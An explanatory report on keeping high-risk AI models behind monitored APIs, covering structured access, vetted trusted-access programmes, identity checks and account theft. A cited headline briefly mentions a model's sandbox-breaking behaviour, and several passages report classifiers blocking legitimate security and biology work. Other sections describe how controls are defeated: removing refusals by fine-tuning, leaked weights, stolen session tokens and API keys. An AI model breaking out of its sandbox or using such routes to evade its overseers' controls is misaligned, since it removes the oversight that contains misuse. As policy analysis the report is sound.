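# Restricting High-Risk AI Models to Monitored API Access: How It Works, How Misuse Is Detected, and Where It Fails

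## What monitored API access is, and the argument for it

Monitored API access lets outsiders use an artificial intelligence (AI) model without getting a copy of it. The developer keeps the model on servers it controls, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can identify users, record what they ask, refuse some requests and close accounts.

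Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to sell AI this way. The arrangement becomes a safety measure when a model could do serious damage, such as by finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit or helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer could keep such a model private, but then nobody outside would benefit from it, and publishing it would be irreversible. Monitored access is an attempt to let outsiders use the model while the developer keeps some control over the harm it can do.

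### Weights, APIs and open-weight models

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, and the finished weights play a large part in determining the model's output for a given input (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to the newsletter *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*.

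Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run or alter the model. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the most advanced models of that time cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished one was vastly cheaper. Many more people could therefore misuse a dangerous model than could build one.

An application programming interface, or API, lets one piece of software send requests to another. To use an AI model this way, the customer's program sends text to the provider's servers, which run the model and return its answer. The model's weights are never sent to the customer. For this report's purposes, a chat website works the same way, except that a person types the text.

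An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that this overstates how open they are, because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. Without these, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts matter much less for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and retrain the model.

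Not everyone who can download a large model can run it, though, because large models need expensive hardware. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish the release of a model from access to it, meaning the practical means of using what a developer has released, such as computing infrastructure. But people can rent the hardware from a cloud company, and the model's developer then can't see how they use the model.

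### Lending the tool and keeping the file

The theory behind monitored access comes largely from Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*. He describes a model as both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that can write essays or sort social media posts when run on the right computer. Publishing the file gives away both. A developer can instead keep the file and answer users' requests, which gives them only the use of the tool. Shevlane calls this structured access, which he defines as a controlled interaction that prevents the user from using the system harmfully or getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. He compares it to laboratories that print DNA to order, where the customer gets the DNA but the laboratory keeps the machine and has to screen the orders.

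Before this, AI researchers had mostly debated which information to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane thinks such selective disclosure works for facts, such as medical records or the number of warheads a country has, because the holder can reveal some and conceal others. It works badly for dual-use technology, meaning technology with both legitimate and harmful uses, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for harmful purposes too.

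His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that it would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce any text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies. Even when developers choose sensibly what to disclose, they cannot take information back after learning that it does harm, and recipients can pass it on.

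Structured access has two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and how. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the system or building another version that lacks the use controls.

Use controls can be built into the software or into the procedure for getting access. Suppose a developer does not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. With a software-level control, it could remove medical text from the training data, but this would remove medical knowledge from the model for all users. With a procedural control, it could ask applicants what they want the model for and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. This leaves the capability intact for other users, and the developer can change the rule without retraining the model.

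Neither sort of use control lasts long without the controls on modification. Someone who holds the weights can train the model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Vetting also stops helping once a vetted user can give the model to an unvetted one.

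In principle a developer could apply all this to a model that runs on the user's own machine. Shevlane describes experimental methods, such as encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or designing the model so that small changes to the weights ruin it. Self-driving cars may need such methods because they can't count on an internet connection. But Shevlane calls the local version an uphill struggle and treats a model on a remote server as the standard case.

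### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI tried selective disclosure first. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it cited the risks of fake news, impersonation in email, and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released a larger version in May and shared the largest ones with partners in AI and security research. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results, and said it aimed only to limit who could do so at first and to allow time for discussion.

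OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after announcing it. The company reported no strong evidence of misuse up to then, but added that it could not be aware of all threats. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. A staged release does not prevent this. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access because the smaller versions were weaker at everything, including harmless tasks, and users could freely modify what they had downloaded.

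In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, the much larger successor, through an API instead, as a private beta for which customers had to apply. OpenAI (2020) gave several reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would pay for research, and the models were so large that few organisations could have run them anyway. An API also made it easier to respond to misuse, since OpenAI could adjust access later if an application turned out to be harmful. The company listed the commercial motive first, and it is hard to say how much the safety motive alone influenced the decision.

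The controls were mostly procedural. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live, asking how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it and what the customer planned to do about misuse. It favoured narrow applications over ones that let people generate any text they liked, and said it would cut off customers whose products served harassment, spam or deception. OpenAI (2020) counted tens of thousands of applications for access by September. After two years of running the API, OpenAI wrote that misuse had often taken different forms from those it had feared most. This partly supports Shevlane's case against selective disclosure, which requires a developer to foresee the harms before publishing.

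Monitored API access gives one company a good deal of power, an objection Shevlane himself raises in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power as people assume. Each user can use the technology but has no say over how anyone else uses it, just as making handcuffs widely available would not give everyone the power to arrest, and those who are already powerful may gain most. The first reply depends on outside rules that did not exist in 2020. Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI decided for itself which uses of GPT-3 to permit.

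### Customising a model at arm's length

Users can adapt a downloaded model to a language, a profession or a company's own documents, which is one of its main attractions. A provider can offer some of this without releasing the weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider fine-tunes the model on its own servers, and the customer uses the adapted model through the API. OpenAI's first API let customers train on their own data. Shevlane suggests that the provider should vet proposed modifications on safety and ethical grounds. He proposes a similar arrangement for researchers who want to study a model's inner workings, in which they submit an analysis program and the developer runs it on the model and returns the results.

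Letting customers fine-tune a hosted model brings back part of the problem that hosting was meant to solve, because they can train away the model's refusals. Toh and Jain cite Zhan and colleagues, who did this to a closed model through its fine-tuning API. In Toh and Jain's view, a provider can detect such an attack and withdraw the altered model, whereas a developer can do neither once the weights have been downloaded. The provider may still fail to detect an attack, but it can at least inspect the uploaded examples.

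### What monitored access is not

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with staged, hosted, API and downloadable access in between. For containment, the important point on this scale is where the developer first gives out a copy of the weights.

Withholding a model altogether keeps its weights with the developer but also prevents outsiders from using it. In Shevlane's view, this harms safety as well as forgoing the model's benefits, because outside researchers cannot study it.

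Open release is at the other end. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), drawing on Kapoor and colleagues, describes open-weight models as distinctive partly because more people can access them, they are easier to customise and can be run locally, and the developer cannot withdraw access or monitor use. Licences can forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues consider them hard to enforce.

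A gated download gives the developer less control than monitored access does. The developer vets applicants and sends the model file to those it approves, so it controls who gets the first copies and little else. Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers this way in February 2023. Within a week, according to *Frontier AI Regulation*, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. Solaiman acknowledges that this kind of gating still creates some barrier to sharing, but considers it technically unreliable.

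An open-weight model hosted by another company is a hard case, because the service may look the same to customers as monitored access but does not contain the model. DeepSeek published its model R1 in January 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use and modification, which, as Inc. Russia notes, allowed cloud companies to offer it independently of DeepSeek. Microsoft was one of them, and Stoyanovich's testimony to a US House committee cites its announcement of R1 on the Azure cloud service. Customers of such a service send requests through an API, and the host can check identities, keep records, screen requests and close accounts. However, a customer who loses the account can download the same model and run it unobserved.

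| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can watch the use | What happens when access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The developer | There is no outside use | Does not arise |
| Monitored API access | The developer | The developer | The user loses the model |
| Gated download | Every approved recipient | Nobody but the recipient | The recipient keeps the file |
| Open release | Anyone | Nobody but the user | The user keeps the file |
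| Open-weight model on a third party's API | Anyone, including the host | The host, for its own customers | The user can download the model or change hosts |

Inc. Russia reports that under DeepSeek's policy on systemic risks, the company may decline to publish the weights of its most capable models but still sell access to them, because it can control requests to a cloud service and update its protections.

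### The containment argument

The case for monitored access applies only to models that could do serious harm. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that keeps its own models closed, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Toh and Jain likewise want weak models to be as open as possible. The argument is that the developer of a dangerous model can let people use it and still contain the danger if the following six things are true.

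1. The weights stay with the provider. Nobody outside obtains the file, by theft or otherwise.
2. The provider can tell who its users are, and can choose who gets which capability.
3. Misuse leaves traces in what the provider can observe, and the provider can tell them from the traces of legitimate use.
4. The provider acts on what it finds in time to prevent the harm, or most of it.
5. The outputs do not let users rebuild the capability, for instance by training a model of their own on them.
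6. No equally capable model is available elsewhere without controls.

These premises support two aims that are easy to confuse. One is to prevent misuse, meaning particular harmful acts such as getting working attack code from the model. The other is to prevent proliferation, meaning the spread of the capability to people the developer cannot monitor or stop.

Preventing misuse on the provider's own service depends on premises 2, 3 and 4. Premise 2 is needed because blocking harmful requests regardless of who sends them is not enough for dual-use work. The same question about a software flaw may come from an engineer repairing it or from someone planning to exploit it, and a ban has little effect if the person can come back under another name. When the safeguards fail, the failure is usually partial. The provider cannot recall a harmful answer it has already given, but the user has to return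 for the next one, which gives the provider another chance to notice the misuse.

Preventing proliferation depends on premises 1, 5 and 6. A provider could catch every harmful request and still fail at this if a thief copied the weights, or it could be bad at catching misuse even though no copy of the model ever leaked. The aims overlap at premise 5, because stopping customers from collecting outputs to train a rival model requires the provider to identify them, recognise the pattern and cut them off, as it would with any other abuse.

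The company that hosts R1 can fully satisfy premises 2, 3 and 4, and may well prevent a good deal of misuse on its own servers. But premises 1 and 6 are false in its case. Premise 6 is clearly false because the uncontrolled alternative is the same model.

A developer that keeps its weights has least control over premise 6, which depends on what other developers publish. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an equally capable model is free to download, a provider can prevent misuse of its own service, but the attacker loses only the time and money it takes to switch. Preventing the harm itself, wherever the attacker goes for help, requires all six premises to hold.

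## Deciding who may use which capabilities

Under the second premise of the containment argument, a provider must choose who gets which capability, because blocking dangerous cybersecurity work for everyone would also stop the people who protect hospitals and banks. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities that the provider blocks for everyone else.

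### One model, several products

A provider can sell one set of weights as several products by changing the safeguards around it. For each request, the provider's software checks what the account is approved for. If an ordinary account requests attack code, a classifier (a smaller automated system that labels requests or answers as allowed or harmful) may block the request. The provider may then answer with a less capable model, an arrangement called a fallback. The same request from an approved account goes to the full model.

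According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share an underlying model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is for vetted users. Fable's classifiers block penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and most biology research. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests instead, and blocked biology questions go to Opus 5. Outside the blocked areas, Fable and Mythos perform almost alike. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

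OpenAI does the same with one tier of Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Blue* describes that tier as an alias for the company's flagship general models with safeguards set for defensive work. But OpenAI also trains separate cybersecurity models, so some of its products differ in their weights too.

How much this matters depends on the request. OpenAI ran an internal test of high-risk tasks, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. Shivam, in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reports that the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2% on a Blue account. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol with further training, completed 95%. For the riskiest work, then, approval for Blue changed almost nothing. (The test doesn't show how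 much of the jump to 95% came from the extra training and how much from looser safeguards.)

Providers can also confine the extra access to part of a customer's organisation, so that the organisation's other staff and its own customers are less likely to get it by accident. At OpenAI, an API customer's administrator turns Daybreak on for a named project. With some models, the standard safeguards still apply unless a request specifies the relaxed ones. Anthropic's API customers assign the access to a particular workspace other than the default one.

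### Project Glasswing

Anthropic initially gave very few users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, the company said it did not plan to make it generally available. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft company post, made public by mistake, had described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

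The evidence came from Anthropic itself, but it was specific. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes some of it, from a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. The earlier model Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

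Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in its Project Glasswing, among them Amazon's cloud business AWS, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own foundational systems, through work such as searching for flaws in code and penetration testing. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), access was initially limited to organisations on an allow-list, which would hear from their AWS account team. Priority went to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

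Willison was not on the list. He noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the risk was credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

### Fable, Mythos and the verification programmes

Anthropic had said it needed better safeguards before it could offer such a model widely. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, the first version with those safeguards, alongside the restricted Mythos 5. According to Verdict's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards and API access*, Anthropic called the safeguards conservative, said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged they would sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group through Glasswing, in partnership with the US government. After a suspension that June, it restored access for a set of US organisations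 once the government approved.

Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks doesn't confirm this, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers had begun to let more harmful requests through.

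Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page explains how security professionals can get access to more capabilities than Fable offers. Until October 2026, the programme had one tier and covered only some Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic's less restricted lines. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
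|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, validating flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Organisations applying for Defense Access verify their business, describe their security work and attest to basic account security. Red Team Access requires much more. A company's in-house red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must prove that the company runs a serious security programme, through either a recognised audit certificate or a scheme that has paid outsiders to report bugs for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each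 test in advance, and show its skill through certifications, public work or a redacted test report. A testing firm can rely on one strong proof, such as accreditation by a professional body or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. The US government takes part in every review. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into this tier without requiring reapproval for the models that were current at the time.

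Some uses remain prohibited at every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug research, but work for clients needs a separate application. Anthropic will approve a service in which the applicant's staff run the model and the client receives only the finished result. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

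Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is newer and less documented. On 27 August, Anthropic said that Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development queries and that biologists would have to use Opus models for now. It also said it was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs (2026) described the programme as invite-only in September. By November, researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, but neither that page nor the Mythos page gives admission criteria.

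Anthropic has also found a way to share some of the benefits of Claude Mythos 5 without choosing users so carefully. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly. Anthropic's product Claude Security therefore runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, without the customer ever prompting the model. This seems to reduce risk, although a list of unfixed flaws in widely used code would also be valuable to an attacker.

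### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, two months before Glasswing. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions based on the request alone had hindered legitimate work, so the company began to consider the user's identity too. Trusted users still could not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorisation. Researchers who needed still more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only scheme. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work.

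In August OpenAI expanded the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. According to OpenAI, Blue gives approved defenders the general models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, while Red adds the specially trained models for vulnerability research and testing exploits. Individuals, companies and governments apply through separate routes. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most businesses to start with Blue, and Red needs separate approval. OpenAI does not allow approved customers to resell access or pass it on to outside users.

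GPT-6 Astra, released in September, made these divisions more important. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI explains in its *Safety overview* (2026) that such a model, if suitably equipped, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

OpenAI nevertheless sold Astra widely and restricted its cybersecurity abilities instead of the whole model. Only Red customers get fewer refusals from Astra, while Blue customers get the same safeguards as the public. Blue customers can get fewer refusals from two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI says it is working to extend this to Astra.

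The tier above that is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI gave it first to selected Red customers in November and planned to widen access among Red customers later. Early users included security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. Organisations need approval for this model in addition to their Red status, and API requests must come from approved networks by default.

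### A few users or many

Anthropic began Glasswing by vetting a limited number of organisations and giving them a model that nobody else had. When it started Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI relied more on standard identity checks. It now puts the number of security professionals in Daybreak in the "thousands", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

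A provider with fewer customers can vet each one carefully and watch their accounts closely. These customers also have reputations and contracts to lose. But everyone else has to wait, including people who maintain important software that the provider has overlooked. Standard checks can give more of these people access, but they rely on evidence that a determined impostor may be able to fake.

A short list of organisations can still give many people access. Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a tier that allows each organisation up to 25 seats. If the roughly 150 organisations added to the project filled all their seats, about 3,750 people would have access, and Anthropic would not have vetted most of them individually. It requires organisations in the upper two tiers to attest that they run background checks, but leaves employers to judge each person. Even with close vetting, an insider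 at a trusted company remains a risk.

By autumn the schemes had become similar, with light checks for defensive work and heavier ones for offensive testing. This seems sensible, since an impostor wrongly admitted to the lower tier gains less. But it also makes the boundary between tiers important, and the lower tier can be too weak to be useful. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. After GPT-6 Cyber came out, The Vanguard USA reported complaints from some researchers that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's own figure of 2% for high-risk requests on Blue gives the complaint some support.

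### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic described Glasswing as giving defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. This is an example of differential access, a strategy of deciding who can use an advanced capability so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers, often by getting it first.

The case for differential access is that if a developer refuses a capability to everyone, attackers may still get it. They can use open-weight models slightly behind the best ones, steal a restricted model or, if they work for a capable state, develop their own. Defenders who obey the rules go without, and the organisations they protect become more exposed. On this view, a developer needs to ask how people could misuse a capability, which defenders could use it safely, and what happens if those defenders don't have it.

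More dangerous capabilities warrant tighter restrictions. Developers can promote access to weaker capabilities for everyone, even by releasing open weights. For stronger ones, they can manage access with identity checks and controls on particular functions. For the most dangerous, they can deny access by default and admit only a few defenders. Others can still benefit indirectly. For example, a government could keep a very capable model to itself and use it to run simulated attacks on other organisations to show them where their defences fail.

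Developers also have to choose among defenders, based on how much depends on each one and how safely and competently it can use the model. A company whose software runs on millions of machines is a good early choice by both standards, because each flaw it fixes protects all its users. A small water utility may be just as critical to the people it serves but have nobody who can operate the model or secure the account, so it needs a finished tool or a security firm that works on its behalf. Glasswing's first partners fit this reasoning well, as does Anthropic's later move to sell scans and patches through Claude Security.

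The head start helps defenders only if, once they find a flaw, someone writes a fix and users install it before an attacker finds the same flaw. Organisations that patch slowly gain little from an early warning, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw on machines that don't have the fix yet. How long the head start lasts depends on when comparable models become available without controls.

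The argument is weaker in biology. A software company can fix a flaw for millions of people with one update, but no equivalent exists for a pathogen, and a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. The purpose of a trusted access programme for biologists is therefore more to let useful research continue despite the safeguards than to stay ahead of attackers.

### Applicants with nobody to vouch for them

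A security researcher in a poor country might work alone, finding flaws in popular software and reporting them to its makers, with no employer in the field and no certifications.

She can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, which is open to applications from any individual with a paid plan, a government photo ID and a phone that can take a selfie. Anthropic says the tier is for people including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Approval would let her use Mythos to validate flaws and analyse malware.

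She could not use it for exploit development, which Anthropic reserves for organisations, although researchers often prove that a flaw is serious by writing a working exploit. She could register a company, and a recent CVE credit in its name might be enough evidence of skill. If a small firm has no such credit, Anthropic asks for at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. She would also have to attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, which make more sense for a firm with staff.

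OpenAI asks individuals for a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key that meets its specifications. It cannot approve anyone who lives in a region where Daybreak is unavailable, however good their record.

Even with approval, she may not be able to afford much use. Anthropic charges at least $8 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) sent to Mythos 5.2 and $40 per million tokens it produces. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that one OpenAI search for flaws in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million. Both companies offer subsidies, but mainly for other kinds of applicant. Anthropic's $35 million fund is for organisations that help secure open-source software. OpenAI has promised $1 billion for defenders short of resources, including local governments, community banks and utilities, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak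 AI in Defenders’ Hands*. OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, also invites applications from open-source maintainers, so her chances would improve if she maintained a project.

A biologist in the same position fares worse. Fable would pass most of his research questions to Opus 5. For its biology programme, OpenAI requires a verifiable affiliation with an organisation, authority to apply on its behalf and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. An unaffiliated biologist can't meet these conditions, however good his work or reasons. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is also limited to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. A university in a poor country might struggle to meet these requirements, even if its existence is not in doubt.

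Providers have a reason to be more cautious about biologists without an institution than about security researchers without one. A security researcher can build a public record of reported flaws without an employer, while a biologist's institution usually supervises the laboratory and enforces its safety rules. A provider that admits an unaffiliated biologist loses that supervision. But affiliation is only a proxy for trustworthiness, and a strict affiliation rule can admit a malicious employee of a famous laboratory while keeping out an honest outsider who lacks the documents.

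### Private companies as gatekeepers

These programmes leave decisions of public importance to private companies. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it also decides the new application.

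Selection can also affect competition. Fortune reported that shares in several security companies fell by between 5% and 11% after it revealed that Mythos existed, because investors feared that AI would reduce demand for their products. A security firm with access to such a model can build products that its rivals may not be able to offer. Glasswing's early partners included some of the largest technology companies, which needed help less than many other defenders did. The best argument for choosing them is that billions of people use their software, so fixing it also protects people who will never qualify for access. Subsidies and individual applications reduce the unfairness further, though the AI companies also decide who receives subsidies and which applications to approve.

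Whole countries may also have to wait for access. Daybreak is available in more than fifteen countries, which is a small part of the world, and attackers don't limit themselves to those places. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed reasons for turning an organisation away, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to give access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The company has since removed this list from the page, so applicants can no longer read there how it weighs their country.

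The concern about compelled access is legitimate, because vetting a company offers little protection if a government can order it to hand over its account. Restricting access for this reason is still hard on honest defenders, who cannot change their country's laws. A foreign customer might also point out that American companies are subject to a government too, which helps decide who gets Specialized Access.

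Shevlane responded to worries about concentrated power by arguing that a developer can keep the weights while letting outside bodies make decisions about access. The US government's role is a limited example. Anthropic does not decide alone who gets the most sensitive access, but the government is accountable to American voters, and the security researcher and the biologist have no say in what it decides.

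Professional bodies may be a more promising model. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from CREST, which certifies penetration testers, and full membership in FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, as evidence for Red Team Access. Outside bodies therefore already do part of the vetting, although Anthropic makes the decision. A scientific academy or regional security organisation could similarly check the past work of people without an employer and vouch for them. To answer the objection about power as well, the companies would have to let such bodies set some of the criteria and hear appeals.

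## Knowing who the customer is

Vetting a security researcher does little good if somebody else uses her account. To know its customers fully, a provider would have to confirm that each account has a valid means of payment and establish which person or company legally holds it, who is using it at a given moment, and who the end users are if the customer gives others access to the model.

A provider can know who holds an API account without knowing who is using the model. Suppose a small software company opens an account with a company card and its registration papers. The provider now knows who pays and who is legally responsible. It gives the company an API key, a string of characters that the company's software sends with every request to show which account to charge. An engineer then builds the model into a product with a thousand users, whose requests all arrive under that key. If a thief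 copies the key, his requests arrive under it too.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for differential access in cybersecurity, distinguishes between deciding whether to admit an applicant and authentication, which means confirming at each login that the user is the person who was admitted. Commercial identity checks deal mostly with admission, so they offer less protection against thieves, who mostly get around authentication. For riskier models, the paper suggests that developers might allow access only from secured terminals in controlled facilities.

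### What each check proves

An email address shows only that someone can read messages sent to it. In August 2026 Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, described sign-up fraud at an AI video service with free trials. It counted more than 105,000 attempts to register, probably by bots, from 251 internet addresses. The sign-up list also included disposable email domains. (Okta has given two different periods for these attempts. The study says three years, while Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, says one month.)

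A payment card adds evidence that the customer can pay, and usually a name. But the card may be stolen, and even if it isn't, it doesn't show who will use the model.

Identity documents are harder to obtain. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API, because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its policies. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, the process required a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days.

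OpenAI now has separate checks for people and businesses, described in its *API Organization Verification*. A person shows an original physical document, such as a passport, and may have to take a selfie. A business gives its legal name and address and, if asked, a tax number and proof that the applicant is authorized to act for it. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would require a government ID and a live selfie for some new accounts, using the verification company Persona.

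OpenAI also lets each person verify only one account or organisation. This may be the most useful part of the scheme, because a verified account is harder to replace than an unverified one. Someone who loses it needs another person's documents to verify a new account.

Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that relying on such a check alone would give "a false sense of security". She said that OpenAI was verifying organisations, not their individual users, and that criminals could hijack a verified customer's login.

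A hardware passkey makes that harder. It is a login credential on a physical device, which the user plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standard, says no phishing email can steal it. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber would need one from 1 September. According to Biometric Update, members without one could keep using ChatGPT but would return to standard model access.

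A thief can get into an account protected by a passkey by stealing a session token, which the website leaves on the user's computer after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Malicious software can copy the token, and a thief who has it can skip the login. *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes the head of the login company HYPR, who overstates the protection by claiming that passkeys "completely neutralize credential theft". Kirk, a director at Okta, examined a collection of stolen data that appeared on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for large technology and AI companies, along with dozens of working API keys.

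Passkeys are also hard to use with APIs, because a program running unattended can't tap a physical key. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that customers cannot fully automate their use of API keys for these services. Nor do passkeys stop an approved user from logging in and handing the laptop to a colleague.

| Check | Means of payment | Legal identity | Person typing | End user behind an intermediary |
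|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | No | No | No | No |
| Payment card | Yes | Weak evidence | No | No |
| Government ID and selfie | No | Yes, for one person | Only during the check | No |
| Business documents | No | Yes, for the company | No | No |
| Hardware passkey | No | No | Shows that someone has the registered key at login | No |

### Stolen access

A thief who takes over a verified account also benefits from its good record. Security researchers call stealing access to AI models "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs). The firm Sysdig coined the term in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*.

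By November 2026 the practice had grown enough for Google Threat Intelligence Group to publish a report on it, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Google's security business, Mandiant, had responded to several incidents that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Unauthorised charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before the thieves lost access.

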